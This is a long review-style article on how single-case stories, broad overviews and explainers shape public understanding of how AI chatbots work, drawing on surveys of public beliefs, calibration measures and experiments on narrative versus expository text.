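# Which media formats improve public understanding of how AI systems work

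## Mental models, media formats and how understanding is tested

Public understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) means what people outside the field believe about what AI systems are, how they work, what they can do and how fast they are changing. Morris (2026) notes in *VET*, an article on how to sort public claims about AI, that most adults have no access to formal teaching on the subject, so news and social media shape much of what they know. Researchers in psychology, education and communication have begun to test which kinds of media give people a more accurate picture, and which only make them more confident or more frightened. These tests compare people's beliefs with correct answers, and the correct answers about AI have changed a good deal even since 2025.

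### Mental models

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something operates, which they use to predict and explain what it does. The picture is always partial. Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded system dynamics, observed in 1971 that nobody has a whole city or government in their head, only selected concepts and relationships that represent it. Doyle and Ford (1997), in *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*, quote him calling such models fuzzy and incomplete.

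The home thermostat is a well-known example. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed Michigan residents about their heating and inferred two theories of how the thermostat works. On the "feedback" theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold the setting. On the "valve" theory, it works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting makes the heat come faster. Someone who holds the valve theory will wrongly predict that a cold house warms up sooner with the dial at 85°F than at 68°F. An ordinary furnace runs at one constant rate, so the room reaches 68°F at the same time on either setting, and the higher setting only keeps the furnace running afterwards. Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans held the valve theory.

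Bill, who explained the valve theory to Kempton most clearly, sometimes set the dial only to the temperature he wanted and put up with the cold while the house warmed, because he felt that turning it up high was sinful. Anyone who saw only how he set the dial would have thought he held the feedback theory. Kempton also found that heating engineers accept the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct, though he thought that both theories distort how heating works and that each causes its own mistakes. A lay model can evidently leave out most of the engineering and still be good if people's predictions from it come true.

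People use their mental models of chatbots in the same way. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes how Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro found that users reacted differently when a chatbot's reply made no sense. Users with a background in computer science or long practice treated the reply as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model had acted of its own accord and came away with an uncanny feeling and a general fear of AI.

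### Three formats

A single-case story follows one person, incident or system through a sequence of events. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin (2026) cites in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, would suit this format well. An airline's chatbot gives a customer wrong information, the dispute goes to a tribunal, and the tribunal holds the airline liable and rejects the idea that the chatbot could bear separate responsibility.

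A broad overview covers many uses, risks, figures or viewpoints instead of following one case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts wrote to inform policymakers, is a very long example. It covers cyberattacks, the labour market and companion apps, with no character or incident connecting them. A two-page magazine feature with a paragraph on each of those subjects would also be a broad overview.

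An explainer is a text, video or interactive page meant to show how something works. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) includes the script of one. Its narrator describes a loop in which the model takes in text, predicts the next word, adds that word to the text, and starts again with the longer text. Psychologists call this a mechanistic explanation because it gives the steps by which a cause produces its effect.

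Format is separate from medium and from tone. The airline story could be a newspaper article, a podcast or an animated film, and it could be alarming or funny, but it would still be a single-case story. Experimenters have to separate the three. If they compare a frightening film about one victim with a calm printed overview, and the two audiences end up with different beliefs, they can't tell whether format, medium or tone caused the difference. Real productions also mix formats (a documentary may open with a victim and stop halfway for an animation of a neural network), which makes it harder to apply results from experiments that isolate one format.

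### What an accurate picture contains at the end of 2026

Lin's short account of language models is meant for this sort of comparison, and recent documents from laboratories update it.

Developers train a model by splitting a huge amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and running them through a network of simple connected units that assigns a probability to every possible next token. When a prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. Nobody writes rules of grammar or chemistry into the network. Lin stresses that the trained network is not a table of stored replies, since the probabilities depend on the whole input and most output recombines patterns from many sources, although models sometimes reproduce passages word for word. The weights stay fixed after training, so the model does not keep learning while people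 chat with it.

After this stage, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and then by reinforcement learning, which makes replies that earn a higher reward more likely. The reward is often based on human raters' preferences. Lin points out that this later training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, though many people picture it as a filter that makes an unchanged model polite. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the time of use, which lets "reasoning systems" write out intermediate steps before they answer.

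The public uses AI models through products, which may add web search, a calculator, hidden instructions, safety filters and stored notes about the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The word "memory" is likewise used for information that a chatbot product holds in different places. Lin distinguishes between what the weights hold, what is in the current conversation, and the logs and profiles that the company keeps outside the model.

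Some products work as agents, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as systems that plan and act on their own to reach complex goals. The software around the model treats part of the model's output as a command, such as "run this program", carries it out, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This loop can go on for many hours. Before the November 2026 release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's testers used the models to solve two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

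Capable AI systems still make false statements confidently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how models are scored. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so training for the highest score favours guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that human raters make the problem worse because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can assess their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but a user cannot tell from the tone of a reply whether it is true.

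Finally, developers designed the training procedure and can read out every weight, but they have no complete account of how the weights produce a particular answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of its models and has now shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Reading what a model writes may also become a weaker check on its reasoning, since Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lay readers are wrong to believe either that engineers programmed each reply or that nobody knows anything about how the systems work.

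The common remark that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" is true of one part of the system. The model learned by predicting tokens, and it still produces every reply token by token, even when an agent is partway through a long task. But "only" is misleading. Later training has changed which continuations are likely, so the predictions no longer simply mirror the text the model first learned from. The word also leaves out everything around the model. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases. The model still predicted tokens, but the system scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The phrase also describes the network's output but not the computation that produces it, so nobody can tell from the phrase alone that a model will fail at physics.

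The opposite mistake is to infer from fluent prose that the system has beliefs and feelings like a person's. Lin states flatly that current models lack consciousness, while Morris writes that most scientists and philosophers do not accept claims that AI is conscious now, but that no current method can settle the question. A test question about whether chatbots are conscious therefore measures whether people agree with most specialists. Questions about training, tools, memory and errors have firmer answers.

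### Four measures of understanding

Researchers use factual questions to check whether a person knows something that a text or film may have stated outright, such as whether a chatbot's model keeps learning from each conversation. These questions are easy to score, but a person can answer them correctly by remembering one sentence without understanding what follows from it.

Asking people to predict what will happen in new cases tests their mental models more directly. Kempton, for example, asked Bill to imagine being cold at home and say what he would do with the dial. A similar question about AI could describe a user who tells a chatbot that it has the date of a village fair wrong, after which the chatbot apologises and gives the right date. Respondents would then predict whether this correction will affect the answer a stranger gets the next day. Normally it will not, because the correction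 is stored in the first user's conversation, or perhaps in that user's profile, and does not change the model's weights. Such questions need careful wording. "Can a chatbot report last night's football scores?" has no right answer unless the question specifies whether the chatbot can search the web, and a question that was sound in 2023 may be wrong now.

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Researchers measure it by asking people how confident they are in each answer, then comparing their average confidence with the share of answers they got right. Someone who is 90% sure on average and gets six out of ten right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Someone who is 50% sure on average and gets five out of ten right is perfectly calibrated but still knows little, so calibration is informative only alongside the test score.

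Self-rated understanding is how well people say they understand something, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings are easy to collect, but people often rate their understanding higher than they can demonstrate. Users' ratings of the AI system need the same caution. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* gives researchers a way to record how reliable a model seems to its users, but a model can seem reliable to people who have missed its errors.

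The measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Mia and Tom each spend ten minutes with a different piece about chatbots. Before and after, they answer five factual questions and ten questions about new cases, rate their confidence in their answers about the new cases, and rate their own understanding.

| | Mia before | Mia after | Tom before | Tom after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
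| Factual questions right (of 5) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| New cases predicted correctly (of 10) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Average confidence on new cases | 50% | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Confidence minus share correct | +10 points | +40 points | +20 points | −5 points |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

A researcher who used only the factual questions would rate the two pieces equally good, while self-ratings would strongly favour Mia's. But Mia predicts a chatbot's behaviour no better than before and is now much surer of her wrong answers. Tom has doubled his prediction score, though he does not feel he has learned anything. His gain is the one that would help someone decide whether to trust a chatbot's legal citation.

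### Fatalism, complacency and other attitudes

Fatalism is the belief that nothing people do will change the course of AI. It differs from pessimism because a pessimist may expect terrible harm from AI but think a good law would prevent it, while a fatalist may look forward to abundance that no government could stop. Researchers distinguish the two by asking people about their efficacy beliefs, which are beliefs that an action would work and that they or their society can take it.

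Complacency means being less concerned about a system, or checking it less, than the evidence warrants. Checking is easier to measure than concern, because an experimenter can plant an error in a chatbot's answer and count how many people catch it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the tendency to trust such output without enough scrutiny "automation bias". Concern about AI's effect on society is harder to measure because someone has to decide how much concern the evidence warrants, and experts differ. Morris argues that "AI Normalcy" accounts, which expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity or the personal computer did, may make readers complacent by leading them to think they have more time to prepare than they do. She cites recent events, including AI results in mathematics and cybersecurity, that give good reason to doubt the slow forecast, but her article does not test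 whether people who read such accounts prepare less.

Neither outcome measures understanding, and neither do trust, worry or enthusiasm. Morris's framework helps show why, because it separates valence (how good or bad someone takes AI to be) from beliefs about how well AI works and how fast it is advancing. Valence can change while those beliefs stay the same. Suppose two people watch a documentary and their scores on a scale of concern rise by the same amount. One now thinks that chatbots bear grudges, while the other has learned that a chatbot can invent a court ruling as confidently as it describes a real one. Only the second person understands AI better than before.

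### What each kind of study can establish

Researchers can use a survey to learn which beliefs tend to go together and, if the sample is representative, what a population believes at one moment. A survey does not show where those beliefs came from. For example, if people who watch documentaries about AI know more about it than others do, the films may have taught them, or people who already know a lot may choose such films.

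A randomized experiment can settle that kind of doubt by assigning participants by chance either to get the material or to join a control group that does not. Any difference between the groups that is too large for luck must then come from the material. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which physicians who could consult the model GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than a control group with conventional resources, a gap too small to distinguish from chance, although GPT-4 by itself beat the control group by 16 points. Without the control group, a good score from the physicians with GPT-4 could have looked like proof that it had helped them. The weakness of experiments on media is that participants read or watch what the researcher gives them and often answer questions minutes later, whereas at home they might have switched it off or forgotten it within days.

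In a before-and-after study, researchers question the same people twice, with the film or event in between, and have no control group. They can measure how much the answers changed but cannot be sure why, since a big news story may have broken in the meantime or the first questionnaire may have made people think more about the subject. The design suits exhibitions and public meetings, where it is impractical to admit visitors at random.

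Field observation shows what people do when no experimenter has set them a task. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* returned to Kempton's question with a year of radiator settings from 47 flats, and found that about a quarter of the households hardly ever touched the controls. Such records establish behaviour more firmly than interviews could, but they don't show the reasons for it. Kempton had used thermostat records that Princeton University researchers collected in New Jersey, and in one house somebody changed the setting at least once an hour while anyone was awake. He took this as evidence of the valve theory, but he had never spoken to the residents and acknowledged that they may simply have been fighting over the temperature.

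## What surveys show people believe about how AI works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the firm Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about AI. They weighted the sample to represent the country, and the margin of error is 3.2 percentage points. About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. The pollsters' own analysis focused on attitudes, but they published the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), by the education scholar Punya Mishra, uses that dataset to examine what people know.

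### One survey, question by question

Most people knew what a chatbot is for. When pollsters asked what these tools do, 86% chose writing and answering questions with text. Only 5% thought chatbots mainly play video games, 5% that they control robots, and 4% that they manage spreadsheets.

Far fewer knew how a chatbot learns to write. Thirty-nine percent chose the correct answer, that it learns from huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles. A third of respondents thought programmers had given it rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. The last answer is partly true, since the later stage of training does use examples of good responses. Graduates and frequent users did better on this question than others, and the youngest adults did best of any age group.

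Respondents did worst when asked what a chatbot does when it replies. Only 28% correctly said that it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned, which is barely better than the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. The most popular answer, with 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% believed that a human in the background writes each answer. These shares add up to 100%, so none of the respondents are recorded as answering "don't know". Some of the 45% may have had no idea how a chatbot works and picked the option that sounded most like a computer.

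Regular users did no better, with 27% giving the right answer and 44% choosing the database. This is a little surprising because they did better on the question about learning, but a chatbot shows its users only finished text, which looks the same whether the software composed it or fetched it. People can evidently learn that AI "read the internet" without connecting that to the reply on their screen.

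The database answer was much less common when people described AI in their own words. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted the replies into 20 groups, partly with software and partly by hand. About 10% compared AI to a tool and 10% to a brain. Another 9% compared it to a search engine, a share that fell over the period, and 5% to a library or encyclopedia, a share that rose. So roughly 14% compared AI to something people use to look things up, while 45% chose the database answer from a list.

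The lower figure isn't necessarily the better estimate. Cheng and colleagues asked about AI in general, not chatbots, and told people that accuracy was not the point. Someone who compares AI to a brain may also still think that AI looks up answers in a database. One respondent described the mechanism, calling AI "a computer predicting the next word", but the researchers were interested in tone, and their software scored that reply as cold and unflattering.

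The study measured anthropomorphism, the attribution of human mental capacities to something that isn't human, by replacing "AI" with a pronoun in each metaphor. A metaphor counted as anthropomorphic if a language model estimated that "he" or "she" was more likely than "it". For example, "AI is a teacher" counts because "He is a teacher" is a more natural sentence than "It is a teacher". By this measure, anthropomorphism rose by 34% over the period. But "AI is a librarian" would presumably count too, even from someone who only meant that AI fetches information, so the rise doesn't establish that more people credit AI with a mind.

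### Is "looks it up" still wrong?

Mishra treats the database answer as a plain misconception, which it is for a chatbot that works from its model alone, because the weights do not hold a table of replies. But many products now search the web before they answer, and the public often meets AI inside a search engine. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 65% of US adults come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran thousands of test queries and found that Google's AI summaries had spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025.

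Even well-informed people argue about how to describe the way AI works. *What Is A Search Engine?* recounts an online dispute that began with a claim by the author Ann Leckie about ChatGPT. One critic objected that it is factually wrong to say ChatGPT does not scan the web for information, since it has built-in search. The sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom replied that Leckie's point was about usability, not technical capacity.

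When a chatbot searches the web, text from the pages it finds goes into the model's input, and the model then writes its reply as usual. The search supplies source material, not a stored reply, and the model can still misreport a page it has just retrieved. "Looking up the exact answer in a database" is therefore a poor description even then, and guessing the next words is still the best of the four options, although it leaves out the search. The question cannot separate respondents who know about web search from those who think every reply is stored in a file, so the 45% probably overstates how many people hold the database misconception.

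The right answer to this kind of question can also depend on the product. *GenAI-101* (Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi, 2025) surveyed US undergraduates in spring 2024 about how likely a chatbot was to answer various questions correctly. Of those who used ChatGPT-3.5, 44% had high expectations that it would correctly name the winner of that year's Super Bowl. They were wrong, because that model had no internet access and its training data ended in 2023. The same expectation would be reasonable for a chatbot with web search.

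Asking about consequences is a sounder approach. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 Americans conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. One statement in the survey was that AI connected to the internet will never make things up. This is false whether or not a given chatbot can search. 68% of respondents disagreed with the statement, and only 9% agreed. If about 45% of Americans do picture a database, most of them apparently don't conclude that the answers must be true.

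Some people trust AI because they believe it draws on information from the web. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked Americans whether they check what AI tells them. One wrote, "No I trust it because it has access to the entire internet." Another said they never checked because the tools draw on data that already exists on the web.

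Rismanchian and colleagues offer some support for a wider link between believing that chatbots look up answers in a database and trusting them too much. Their 568 students answered 14 knowledge questions and rated how likely a chatbot was to succeed at 17 tasks. A clustering algorithm, which groups people with similar answers, put 28% of the students in a group that typically said language models search their data for an answer or for matching code. This group also rated a chatbot "very likely" to succeed at most of the tasks. However, the researchers used both sets of answers to form the groups, so the method favoured groups in which beliefs and expectations go together. The same group also tended to say that chatbots work through multiplication step by step as humans do, and this belief could equally have raised their expectations.

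### Knowing that chatbots make mistakes

Mishra also reports that only 51% of respondents in the Searchlight survey knew what it means for an AI to hallucinate. Another 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions have overwhelmed it. Someone can know that chatbots invent court cases without knowing the term, so these answers don't support Mishra's inference that half the public does not know AI can make things up.

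People showed more understanding of AI's errors when researchers asked about them in ordinary words. Kelley and colleagues at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. In the Wisconsin survey, 74% agreed that a definitive answer from an AI might still be wrong, but only 40% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is "hallucinating".

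Eom and colleagues also included statements about when errors happen:

| Statement | Correct answer | Answered correctly | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definitive answer from an AI might still be wrong | True | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| AI may get a factual question wrong | True | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| AI connected to the internet never makes things up | False | 68% | 24% | 9% |
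| AI always tells the truth if the prompt is well written | False | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way | False | 49% | 36% | 15% |

More people know that AI makes mistakes than know when it makes them. Only about half reject the ideas that a good prompt guarantees a true answer and that AI makes things up because people misuse it. Both ideas imply that the user is at fault. But a model whose training rewarded guessing can invent an answer even to a polite, precise question, so people who hold either belief may be less wary when they have worded a question carefully.

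Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer about checking AI output, 75% said they check it at least sometimes, and a quarter described comparing it with other sources. These self-reports may overstate how often people check, because checking sounds responsible. About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which would not catch a plausible error on an unfamiliar subject.

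People also notice some kinds of failure more than others. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) gave 960 Americans short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, Waso says that no African country has a name beginning with K. In another, a student researching a current event gets long excerpts from an article behind a paywall. Participants were widely aware of failures that show in the output, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of those that begin earlier, such as a developer's questionable collection of data. One possible reason is that people learn about AI mainly by using it, but the survey cannot confirm this.

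### Questions with and without a right answer

Only some of these questions test knowledge. The questions about how a language model learned to write and whether a good prompt guarantees a true answer have right answers. "How often does AI make mistakes?" has at least one wrong answer, "never", but whether "sometimes" is better than "often" depends on the model and the task. The researchers relied on eight specialists to decide which failure each Waso scenario illustrated. As a result, the researchers reclassified two of the 24 scenarios and allowed more than one reading of four others, so a participant who disagreed with the official label was not always mistaken.

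The definitions in a survey can also give away answers. Kelley and colleagues began by telling respondents that generative AI creates content from patterns it has learned from huge amounts of data. This was sensible in a survey about mistakes, but it would have revealed the answer to a question about how AI learns.

Survey questions about trust and enthusiasm have no right answers. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a survey of 2,002 British adults from December 2025. Some 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so many people must have felt both. About two-thirds trusted chatbots at least somewhat for health information. The survey did not cover how often chatbots get health questions right, so it cannot show whether that is too much trust. The sample was also unusually familiar with the technology.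 About 93% had used a language model, compared with 58% for the UK in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, which Enock and Margetts cite.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 212 members of the public with 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI. Among the public, 74% strongly believed that AI can't be creative, compared with 32% of the practitioners. This gap doesn't settle which group is mistaken, because the practitioners also disagreed among themselves, and much of the disagreement is about what "creative" means. If creativity requires intention, a language model may lack it, but if it only requires producing new ideas, the case that a model is creative is much easier to make. The two groups were closer on whether AI can think or be conscious, and about half of all respondents strongly rejected the idea.

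On copyright, 90% of the public and 64% of the practitioners opposed letting companies train models on protected work without consent. Knowing more about neural networks does not make the practitioners better judges of whether this is fair to writers, and they have a professional interest in the answer.

Loakman and Lin's figures for the public also need some caution, because they recruited through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and technology was the largest field among their public respondents, at 30%. Of the public respondents, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. Surveys with more representative samples have found less lopsided opinions.

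### Expected harm and felt influence

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. They came from a panel recruited by probability sampling, so people could not sign themselves up. Of these adults, 39% expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative, 18% expected it to be positive, and 35% thought the good and bad would be about equal.

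People's expectations of AI vary widely by topic, which the averages don't show. In the previous wave, in February and March, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research and only 16% expected it to be bad. In the summer, 58% expected it to harm jobs and 69% expected it to harm privacy. A person could consistently hold all three views, so a single question about whether AI is good or bad misses most of what people think.

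People also expect AI to be worse for others than for themselves. In the Wisconsin survey, 49% called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% called it that risky for themselves. The researchers had first given respondents a description of AI that mentioned it can work without human supervision and replace humans at many tasks, which may have raised these percentages.

In *How Americans' opinions and use of AI differ by age*, McClain (2026) reports for Pew Research Center that young adults are the most likely to think AI will be negative both for society and for themselves. In the Annenberg survey, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Since the youngest adults did best on Mishra's question about how AI learns, their worry does not seem to come mainly from ignorance. However, this compares age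 groups in different surveys, and the young people who know most may not be the ones who worry most.

These findings don't show whether people feel able to influence how AI develops. Eom and colleagues write in their introduction that it is essential to understand whether the public feels it has this influence, but the findings they summarise concern risks, benefits, values and support for research. The closest evidence is about government regulation. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% of US adults had a lot of or some trust in their country to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or none. In the Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

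These figures don't show whether people are fatalistic. A person who distrusts Congress may still believe that a good law would work, and one who complains that the government has done too little may think it is now too late. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg waves, while expectations about AI's effect on the country hardly changed. But Annenberg did not ask about efficacy beliefs, such as whether opponents thought they could stop a data centre.

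### Knowledge and the media people use

Surveys of AI knowledge have gathered little data on where people get that knowledge. Eom and colleagues examined media use, but in relation to support for AI research rather than understanding of AI. Among people attentive to media, especially to news about the political or ethical side of new technologies, 60% supported industry funding of AI research, compared with 52% of the whole sample. The researchers write that attention "increased" support, but people who already favour AI research may be more inclined to follow such news.

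The Annenberg researchers asked how much people had heard, read or seen about AI, without distinguishing between documentaries, headlines and conversations with friends. The answers weren't very stable. When the same people answered again about four months later, the correlation between their two answers was 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to the others. Some people's exposure will have changed in that time, but part of the difference is probably due to poor memory. People would find it even harder to recall which formats they had seen.

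Even if explainers taught nobody anything, a better survey could find that people who watch them know more about AI. In an invented example, the survey covers 1,000 graduates and 1,000 non-graduates. Whether or not they watch explainers, 60% of the graduates and 30% of the non-graduates can say how a chatbot produces its replies. Explainers attract 700 of the graduates but only 200 of the non-graduates. Of the 900 viewers, 480 (53%) answer correctly, compared with 420 (38%) of the 1,100 others. The viewers are ahead by 15 points only because a larger share of them are graduates.

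A researcher who recorded education could compare graduates with graduates, and this particular gap would disappear. Curiosity about technology is harder to record, and it probably leads people both to explainers and to other sources of knowledge. Even if watching explainers did teach people something, the format might not be the reason, because explainers are about how AI works and most news stories are about something else. To test the format, a researcher would have to compare an explainer with a news story that contained the same facts.

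Kelley and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of wording, but they measured only what people liked. They showed respondents short notices like those that appear beside AI output and had them highlight the helpful and unhelpful parts. People favoured reminders to double-check results and disliked being told that AI makes mistakes. These preferences don't establish whether the popular notices would help anyone catch more errors.

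### AI literacy and receptivity to AI

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report that people who know less about AI are typically more receptive to it. Differences in how capable or ethical people thought AI was did not explain this. The researchers' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't understand it, and that this sense of awe makes them keener to use it. Companies and governments that explain AI to the public often hope that understanding will bring acceptance, but this finding counts against that.

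If they are right, a good explainer might make AI less attractive by making it seem less magical. An organisation that judged its explainer by how many people went on to use the product would then count it as a failure, even if every viewer understood AI better. But the finding compares people who already differ in what they know. Those who have studied AI may already have been more sceptical, or may work in jobs where they see more of its failures. A ten-minute lesson may not make newcomers respond to AI in the same way.

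Using AI and understanding it also seem to be linked to different views of it. In the UK survey, people who used chatbots at least weekly scored almost 19 points higher than others on a 100-point scale from "more harms than benefits" to "more benefits than harms". Having a degree made no detectable difference. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study of ChatGPT in which people with more knowledge saw greater risks, while those who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. A survey that asks only how "familiar" people are with AI doesn't separate use from understanding. This may be why Kelley and colleagues found that people who called themselves very familiar with generative AI were more likely than unfamiliar people to trust its results, and also more likely to say that it often makes mistakes.

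Rismanchian and colleagues compared what students expected of chatbots with what chatbots could do, which is a better test of an explanation than acceptance if the aim is understanding. Students who scored higher on the knowledge questions overestimated chatbots on fewer tasks, with a drop of about 6 percentage points for each extra point on the knowledge scale. Among students with the same knowledge, more frequent users overestimated chatbots slightly more often.

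That result depends on how chatbots performed in March 2024, when the researchers tried the tasks on ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. One task was to list five words that each contain the letter "a" twice. The chatbots tended to offer words like "banana", which has three, so the 84% of students who thought success very likely were overestimating them. Today's leading models can do this easily, so those students would now be right, and a sceptic who still believes what was true of chatbots in 2024 would be wrong.

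## Experiments on single-case stories and broad overviews

Surveys do not establish whether people who know more about AI learned it from the media they use. Experiments address this by assigning people what to read or watch. Most experiments on stories and overviews concern other subjects, such as farming, health and poverty, so their findings apply to AI only to the extent that readers face the same difficulty with it.

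### How a story can help

*Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons why psychologists expect stories to be easier to learn from than essays. Events in a story usually happen in chronological order, and one leads to the next, as in everyday life. The characters have goals, and readers use what they know about people to fill in what the author leaves out, such as the hurt a character feels when her friends don't invite her to a party. An essay on an unfamiliar subject allows fewer of these inferences and contains more new words. Stories also tend to stir emotion, which helps memory.

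Absorption in a story may also matter. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called it "transportation", a state in which a reader's attention, imagination and feelings all centre on the story's events. In experiments they published in 2000, people read about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story and the fewer parts of it seemed false to them. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. An absorbed reader may therefore be less likely to notice a story's mistakes.

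Michael Dahlstrom, who studies science communication, concluded in a 2014 review that non-experts find stories easier to understand and more engaging than the usual scientific style. In his earlier experiments, readers were more inclined to accept a claim when later events in the story depended on it than when it was a passing detail. The story of the Air Canada chatbot depends on a wrong answer and on who must pay for it, and readers would probably remember both. The events make sense without an explanation of why a language model produces wrong answers, so a journalist can leave it out and readers can skip it if it is included.

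Mar and colleagues tested the general expectation by combining 37 studies, with 150 comparisons and 33,078 participants. Each study randomly assigned stories and expository texts, such as essays and textbook passages, and tested memory or comprehension the same way for both. Scores were 0.55 standard deviations higher for stories. If scores follow a bell curve, the average story reader did better than about 71% of exposition readers. The advantage was 0.48 for comprehension and 0.72 for memory, though the difference could be due to chance.

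Results varied widely around the average, and some studies found that people understood or remembered essays better. Chance accounted for only about 2% of the variation, and none of the features that the researchers examined, such as the readers' age, clearly explained the rest. Only 42 of the 150 comparisons came from studies that tried to put the same information in both texts. Their average was almost the same as the overall one, at 0.57, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 1.27, so stories may have no advantage when the information is the same. Only four studies tested people after a delay. There were also signs that studies favouring stories were more likely to be published, at least among those that measured memory.

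The combined figure is also hard to use for choosing a format because "expository text" includes both broad overviews and explainers. A story might work better than a rambling overview but worse than a good explainer, and the figure would not show this. Mar and colleagues themselves warn teachers against forcing all information into stories.

Readers' knowledge of people helps them understand stories about people, but it can mislead them when the main character is a chatbot. Someone who reads that a chatbot "refused to admit" its error may assume a motive, such as pride, as readily as they would for a human character. The meta-analysis does not cover this risk, but it is plausible because novices have thought that a chatbot acted of its own accord after seeing one odd reply, without a journalist suggesting it.

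### Vivid cases and neglected rates

Communication researchers call a case that illustrates a wider issue an "exemplar" and figures on how common something is "base-rate information". Lefevere, De Swert and Walgrave note in *Effects of popular exemplars in television news* that base-rate information usually represents reality well but lacks vividness and is hard for viewers to absorb. Dolf Zillmann and others have studied the effects of news reports that contain both.

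For *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996), Zillmann and colleagues wrote several versions of an article about American family farms, a minority of which were in trouble. One version described only failing farms, another described failing and successful farms in proportion to their real numbers, and a third included some successful farms but too few to be proportional. All versions also gave general information about the problem, which was precise in some and vague in others.

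Readers then estimated how many farms were failing. Those who had read only about failures were the least accurate, even though the article contained the information they needed to correct their impression. Those who had read the proportional set were the most accurate. The differences persisted when the researchers waited a week or two to ask the questions.

This finding should carry over to AI fairly well, because readers are again estimating how often something happens from a few cases and a figure. The remedy is harder to apply, since a tool that fails 2% of the time would need 49 successes in print for every failure, and no newspaper would run them. Readers' assumptions about other people may also matter. In *Do third-person perceptions amplify exemplification effects?*, 112 participants saw a single user's comment about a course on a mock website for rating professors. Such a comment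 could have a stronger effect when readers believe that media sway other people.

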